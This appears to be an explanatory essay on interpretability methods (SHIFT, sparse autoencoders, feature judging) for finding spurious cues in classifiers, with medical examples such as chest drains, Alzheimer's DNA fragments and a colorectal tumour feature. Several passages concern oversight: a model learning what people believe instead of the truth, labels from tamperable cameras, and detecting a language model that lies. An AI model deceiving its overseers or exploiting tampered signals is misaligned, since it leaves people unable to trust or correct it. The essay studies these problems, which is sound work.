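The hospital could solve its problem by X-raying patients before treatment. Marks was more concerned with tasks whose answers people can't check. Suppose developers train a model to recognise true statements, using labels from well-informed people. One model might learn what is true, and another what well-informed people believe. The two models would differ only on statements that well-informed people get wrong. Nobody has the right labels for those statements, so even an overseer who found a disagreement would not know which model to trust.

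Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, raise the same concern about models trained on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the training reward equally well. They argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, even if it predicts well. They propose looking inside the model at the concepts it uses.

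### SHIFT, step by step

The SHIFT method removes a spurious cue without labelled examples that separate it from the sound one. In a test on short professional biographies, all the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

1. *Train the classifier.* The researchers added a simple classifying layer to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained only that layer.
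2. *Find the features that matter.* They used sparse autoencoders to split the model's internal activity into features, then estimated how much worse the classifier would do if each feature were set to zero. They measured this by the change in −log(probability of the right label). If switching off a feature lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, for example, its effect would be 0.51 − 0.05 = 0.46. They kept the 67 features with large effects.
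3. *Judge each feature.* For each one, a person looked at the passages of general text where it was most active, and at the words whose probability changed most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of these had to do with gender.
4. *Switch off the irrelevant features.* They set all 55 to zero.
5. *Retrain, if needed.* They trained the classifying layer again on the same biographies, to recover any accuracy lost in the previous step.

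To score the result, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
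| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier did not use gender. The worst group is whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, had the lowest accuracy. The keyword classifier's only input was how closely a biography matched 20 words that the researchers had picked, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

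The most informative comparison is with the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, which were chosen using balanced data and labels that SHIFT doesn't use. The human choices gave the same overall accuracy as these 55 and did better on the worst group. The researchers also tried to judge individual neurons, the model's basic units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

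It was an easy test of judgement, since most people would agree that gender is not evidence of whether someone is a nurse. Someone who already suspected that the model relied on gender could also have swapped "he" and "she" in a few biographies to see whether the answers changed, so SHIFT is most useful to an overseer who doesn't know which cue to suspect.

The test may also have been less strict than it looked. The passages used to interpret the features came from a large collection of general text, which presumably mentions male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that the biographies alone would probably have been enough, because a feature that is active on female pronouns is easy to recognise. The biographies couldn't rule out a feature that responds to those pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks thought this was far-fetched.

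### Can the features be trusted?

Later researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for sparse autoencoders. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, software replaces the human judge by training a detector for the spurious signal and switching off the features that contribute most to it. Someone must therefore already know what the signal is. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

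score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

By this formula, the original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, before retraining. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that human and language-model judges found the automatically chosen features a good fit for their intended concepts.

The benchmark has since proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built artificial data with known true features, along with an autoencoder that represented thousands of them perfectly. At the standard setting, which switches off ten features, the benchmark ranked this autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. When 500 features were switched off, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Chanin recommends not using the benchmark.

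This tested the benchmark, not SHIFT with a human judge, whose success Marks and colleagues measured directly on balanced biographies. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem with the features themselves. In one experiment, they generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four types of autoencoder reproduced the activity fairly well, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones, so if a spurious cue is rare, there may be no feature for an overseer to judge.

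Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model really uses.

Switching features off and measuring the effect, as SHIFT does, is a better check than reading the labels. But Marks and colleagues could confirm the result only because they had balanced data, which an overseer in the hard case lacks. Their autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity, and a cue in that remainder would not have appeared among the 67 features.

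### A language model judges chest X-ray features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used a language model as the judge. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, they trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on 1,152 X-rays. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and half showed neither.

The classifier was a single layer on top of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray model that the researchers left unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder to split RAD-DINO's output into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two halves of the training set. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5 the five training X-rays on which each feature was most active, with the active areas highlighted. Claude described each feature in a phrase and scored it from 0 (clearly evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious),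 with 5 for neutral or ambiguous features.

The instructions for this scoring did not mention drains. The model gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, including features for drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border. In a second version, the researchers told the model about the drain problem and had it look specifically for tubes and lines. They kept 24 features from that version, 18 of which were also among the 38.

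The researchers did not simply switch these features off. They used them to sort a set of 600 X-rays by how strongly the suspect features were active, and compared RAD-DINO's activity for the high-scoring and low-scoring images. This gave them a direction in the model's activity that stood for the spurious cues, and they got better results by adding further directions, for a total of eight. They then trained the classifier with a penalty for using these directions:

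total = classification error + λ × (reliance on the suspect directions)²

One measure of reliance is how much the score changes when the activity moves along a direction. In the invented two-cue model, the penalty would be λ × b², where λ sets its strength, so training would produce the version with b = 0.

To check the result, Fel and colleagues calculated a drain direction from X-rays with drain labels and measured how fully the eight directions captured it. The score was 0.98 with both versions of the instructions, where 1 would mean completely. This is good evidence that the language model had found the drain, but it tests the combined directions, not the 120 individual scores.

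The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain. With ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Training on balanced data raised it to 56.0%, which is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Several versions of the penalty based on the language model's scores did at least as well. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between the repaired classifiers could easily be due to chance.

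The experiment also only partly matched the hard case. The classifier's training set contained no conflict cases, but the set of 600 X-rays did, because the researchers had used drain labels to balance it. They also chose the settings, such as the strength of the penalty, by accuracy on a validation set with labelled drains. A hospital with no conflict cases could have copied the scoring of features, but not the rest of the procedure.

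In both this study and SHIFT, the researchers trained only the final layer. Penalising a cue is harder when the whole network can change. Fel and colleagues trained an entire image network on pictures of birds in which the background always matched the type of bird. When they penalised a fixed direction for the background, the network began to represent the background along a different one. When they recalculated the direction every 100 training steps, accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty. After they tried erasing the background from a middle layer, simple detectors could no longer find it there, but a more flexible detector still could, with an AUROC above 0.98.

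### What the judge has to know already

If an overseer wrongly marked the lung edge as spurious, the penalty in the two-cue model would be λ × a². Training would then produce a model that relies entirely on the drain. That model would fit the hospital's data as well as one that relies on the lung edge, so the overseer's judgment alone determines which cue the model uses.

Fel and colleagues supplied this knowledge in their instructions. They told Claude to count the lung edge and areas without lung markings as evidence of a collapsed lung, but not medical devices, image borders or findings that merely tend to occur alongside the disease. The study shows that a language model can apply such a list to images, but it does not show that the model could write one for a disease that doctors understand less well.

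A judge with such a list can discard a sound cue. For example, a broken rib can puncture a lung and is visible before anyone has diagnosed the collapsed lung, so it could reasonably make a doctor suspect one. But a judge might mark the broken rib as a finding that merely occurs alongside the disease. The risk is greater for signs that no textbook lists, such as some of those the neonatal nurses used. In the biographies, a feature for words about childbirth might look like a gender feature, although midwifery is good evidence that someone works in health care.

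A vague label can also hide a spurious cue. Suppose a feature is active where a thin line crosses the lung, and the judge labels it "line at the lung edge". In the training set, every X-ray with a collapsed lung had a drain, so all five example images might contain both. The highlighting helps show which one the feature responds to if the drain and the lung edge are far apart, but not if they cross. The five images are also less than half a percent of the training set, and the feature may respond to something else in the others.

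Text features have the same problem. When Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features, the researchers often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. A judge could therefore approve a feature as "text about hospitals" when it is mostly active on the word "she" in such text.

### The case for judging features anyway

Defenders of these methods can reply that every solution to the hard case needs information from outside the data. Collecting conflict cases also requires someone to decide which answer is right. Judging features is easier for the overseer than it may seem, because people can often recognise an irrelevant concept they would not have thought to look for. Claude's first set of instructions mentioned medical devices only in general terms, but Claude still picked out both the drains and the heart-monitor leads.

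Marks accepts that this won't work everywhere, and suggests looking for tasks where the spurious concept is easy to recognise. In one example, a model judges whether a vault is secure, and its training labels come from cameras that someone could tamper with. The model must represent the cameras to predict what they show, but not to judge the vault itself. An overseer would therefore have good reason to be suspicious on finding that the model's answer always depended on features for cameras.

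This reply is convincing for vaults and chest drains, but it doesn't help separate truth from human belief. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to well-informed people" would be active on almost all the same sentences, and a judge would probably give them the same label. Marks expected SHIFT to fail completely at this step, because telling the features apart may be as hard as telling the models apart. It may help to study how a feature interacts with others instead of when it is active. For instance, if the supposed truth feature took its input from features about what people believe, that would be evidence that it doesn't represent truth. According to *Samuel Marks*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, Marks now leads a team at Anthropic that tries to oversee models by how they reach their answers. Among other problems, it works on detecting when a language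 model is lying, including when the answers alone don't reveal it.

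## What if the cue is one that no expert knows?

An overseer who checks a model's cues against medical knowledge cannot judge a cue that nobody has described before. Rejecting all such cues would exclude artefacts, but it would also have excluded some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used. Accepting every cue that predicts well would mean accepting the watermark and the chest drain. It is more sensible to treat an unfamiliar cue as a hypothesis and decide how much evidence it needs before anyone relies on it.

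### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Blood contains short pieces of DNA from dying cells. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain diseases, trained a large model called Pleiades on human DNA, including these pieces, then added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The company trained the classifier on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

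Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how the two companies worked out what the classifier relied on. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity in Pleiades' last layer into features and estimated how much each one contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA, but not to fragment length.

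The cue is biologically plausible. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools. A fragment made up of the DNA from one spool and the stretch leading to the next is typically 167 base pairs long. A disease that changes how cells pack their DNA, or how they die, could therefore change the fragment lengths.

To test the idea, the researchers took seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that predicted most consistently when they resampled the training group, and combined them in a simple regression model. They did the same with two other types of measurement, then tested every version on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA:

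| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so this model probably does better than guessing on people like these. We can't tell how much better, because the interval runs from 0.56, which is nearly useless, to 0.95, which is excellent. The interval for methylation includes both 0.5 and 0.78, so methylation may be just as good a cue. If we treat the two results as independent, the gap of 0.23 between them is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Comparing the two models person by person might give a clearer answer, but 25 people is very few. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, a single patient whose score dropped from the top of the list to the bottom would lower the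 AUROC by 0.08.

The researchers also tested their final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where its AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire takes this as a sign that the cue is specific to Alzheimer's and not common to all diseases that destroy brain cells. But if the cue came from how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, it would probably also be missing from a Parkinson's dataset collected differently.

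### Disease or sample handling?

Handling can change the lengths of the DNA fragments in a blood sample. If a tube stands too long before a technician separates out the cells, white blood cells break open and add their own DNA, mostly in longer pieces. Suppose a study collects patients' blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers' blood next door to the laboratory. The patients' tubes will stand longer, and a model could learn to detect the effects of that delay instead of the disease.

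To guard against this sort of problem, the researchers ranked the regions within each person instead of using the raw lengths. A delay that lengthened the fragments by about the same amount everywhere would barely change these ranks, but a delay that affected some regions more than others would change them. The result on the second cohort also makes it less likely that the finding was an accident of the first. However, OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both cohorts come from the same city, and the two studies may have shared some procedures.

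A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take several tubes of blood from the same person, with or without Alzheimer's, process the tubes after different delays, and see whether the classifier's score changes.

Goodfire acknowledges in its post that interpretability shows which features drive a prediction, but not whether they reflect the disease or the way the data were collected. It adds that fragment length may simply correlate with a confounder. Tests on larger cohorts were under way. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* reports that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow.

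Pleiades is already part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. The study may show how well the whole model works, but it will provide little evidence about fragment length unless the researchers also test that cue separately.

### A cue that pathologists learned to see

A cue from colorectal cancer has been through more tests. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) used 3,652 cases from the Medical University of Graz in Austria to develop a network that predicts from microscope slides whether a patient will die of the disease. On two further sets of patients from Graz, the network's AUROC for death within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

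Nine standard facts about the patient and the tumour, such as age and how deep the tumour had grown, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers therefore used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by appearance. Together, the amounts of these 200 groups explained 73–80% of the variation. One group had an average risk score of 2.76, far above the next highest at 0.97. Its patches showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat. The amount of this *tumour adipose feature* in a patient's slides alone predicted death with an AUROC of 0.66 in one set and 0.68 in the other, close to what the whole network achieved.

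Tumour depth was an obvious confounder, because deep tumours are more dangerous and a tumour that grows through the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it. But the feature still predicted survival among tumours in the same depth category. Differences in treatment were harder to rule out, and Wulczyn and colleagues list them as a limitation.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues had two pathologists look for the feature without the network. The pathologists first studied example patches and discussed practice cases. They then scored 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, using ordinary microscopes and without knowing who had died. They chose the same one of four categories in 72% of cases and agreed in 90% on whether the feature was widespread (kappa 0.69). For one established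 warning sign, tumour cells in lymph or blood vessels, other studies have found kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 with the standard stain.

The results for survival are hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio of 2 means that patients in a group died at twice the rate of the 138 patients without the feature. The ratios allow for the stage of the cancer, and 95% intervals are in brackets:

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
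|---|---|---|---|
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues write that the risk depended on how much of the feature was present, but the table shows no increase until the feature is widespread. Their main analysis counted both "several spots" and "widespread" as positive, which gave a ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from the cancer. The second ratio could be due to chance. The records showed only 36 deaths from the cancer, so all the figures in the last column are rough.

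Still, this is much better evidence than we have for the DNA fragments. The patients came from another country, and the pathologists looked at glass slides, so they could not have picked up traces of a scanner or image-processing software, as a network might. Human observers had also established a similar marker on their own, called SARIFA, which links fat cells near the tumour to poor outcomes. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compare the two in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*.

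### Teaching as a test

The pathologists could learn their cue from examples. Two other studies also taught people what a model had learned, to see whether they could use it.

AlphaZero is a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched it for chess concepts that people lack. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the moves it planned to play from the ones it rejected. To check that each candidate concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts already present in grandmasters' games.

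Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and did worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop just to provoke a small pawn move, which makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move.

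The grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility, though they think players this strong are less likely to do so. They had a good control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar control for the grandmasters would have helped.

Eye doctors can't tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient is male or female. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this, then used heatmaps and images altered to seem more male or more female to list 14 possible differences. Nine were statistically significant in 100 new photographs. Only five of those nine held up in another 400, among them more branches in the blood vessels of male eyes and a darker area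 around the optic disc.

Even the differences that appeared again in the second test were smaller. The gap between the sexes in the number of branches was 1.07 times the typical spread within each sex in the first test, and 0.27 times in the second. Differences that pass a small first test tend to look larger than they are, which is a good reason to repeat the test on fresh data.

The researchers then gave 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience about 15 minutes of training. Each person saw pairs of photographs and picked the male eye:

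| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

As with the chick sexers' cue, years of experience gave no advantage once someone had pointed out what to look for. AUROC also measures how often the right one of a pair is picked, so these scores can be compared with the network's own AUROC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. After training, people did nearly as well as this network. But another team's network, trained on about 1.8 million images, reached 0.97, so the retina must contain a lot of information about sex that nobody has yet taught people to use. It is also unclear how much the five signs themselves helped, because the training included 50 practice pairs with the right answers, from which people may have learned other differences.

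If people can be taught the cue, they can perceive it, and it is more than a quirk of one network's internal workings. If they then use it successfully on new cases, it is also predictive there. A confounder could still explain that success. For example, people could easily learn to identify horse pictures by their watermark. The retinal study tested the 14 differences on photographs of men and women of similar age, but the datasets did not record ethnicity. If the ethnic mix differed between the men and the women, it could have contributed to the difference in brightness around the optic disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* provides some independent support, as it reports earlier work that found higher green and blue intensity in women's retinas.

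The chess concepts are less exposed to this problem, because the rules of chess are the same everywhere and AlphaZero's victories are evidence that its ideas work. The lessons showed only that people could learn some of those ideas.

A failed attempt to teach people the cue is even harder to interpret, because the cue may be sound but too subtle or complicated for them to learn. Nobody can see the length of a DNA fragment in a blood sample, but a machine can measure it, and a formula that uses 11 measurements lets others check the cue without using Pleiades.

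### A ladder of evidence

These cases suggest four kinds of evidence to collect for an unfamiliar cue, roughly in order of cost:

| Evidence | Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Fat beside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Replication on new people | 25 people, also from Oxford | 258 patients in another country |
| Checks for confounders | Similar age and sex in the training group; sample handling still open | Still predicts among tumours of similar depth; treatment still open |
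| A tested mechanism | Awaiting experiments | Several proposals, none settled |
| Prospective use | The whole model is in a clinical study | Proposed |

Passing one step is little evidence that a cue will pass the next. The chest drain could pass a replication test but fail a check for confounders. The asthma rule might pass both, since adjusting for age or other illnesses would not remove the association.

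*Prospective* use means applying the cue to patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A hospital can start without risk by running the model on new patients, hiding the results from their doctors, and comparing the predictions with what happens later. This test shows whether the cue is present early enough to be useful. It wouldn't have caught the asthma rule, because that rule was dangerous only if doctors acted on it.

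To find out whether acting on a cue helps, someone has to act on it, preferably in a trial. Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that their network could help identify the stage II patients who would benefit most from chemotherapy, and they call for prospective studies. Their existing results show that patients with widespread tumour cells beside fat died sooner, but not whether chemotherapy would help them more than other patients.

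### Does a cue need a mechanism?

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that people can combine explanation methods with causal reasoning to extract mechanisms, and so learn from models that outperform them. Knowing the mechanism is useful partly because it helps predict when a cue will fail. If short fragments come from a process in dying brain cells, a new type of blood tube shouldn't change what they mean, but if they come from how a laboratory stores its tubes, the cue could disappear when the laboratory changes its routine.

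L'Imperio and colleagues set a different standard for clinical use. They want the tumour feature's biology investigated. But they suggest that pathologists could start using such features in new cases, alongside established ones, once the features predict well across hospitals and pathologists score them consistently. Requiring a known mechanism first would delay the use of helpful cues, perhaps for decades.

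An untested mechanism is also weak evidence. Wulczyn and colleagues offer several such mechanisms for the tumour feature, including obesity, an active role for fat cells near the cancer, and the irregular shape of an invading tumour's edge. Goodfire found that some of the informative DNA regions lie near genes plausibly connected to Alzheimer's, but cautions that nobody knows whether those regions control the genes.

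When a cue is used only to forecast in a stable setting, repeated success on new patients is probably enough. There is more reason to look for a mechanism when doctors will use the cue to choose treatments, or when equipment and patients are likely to change. Both the proposed mechanism and the more mundane explanation then need experiments that could prove them wrong. For the DNA fragments, that means testing laboratory delays as an explanation as seriously as changes in the brain.
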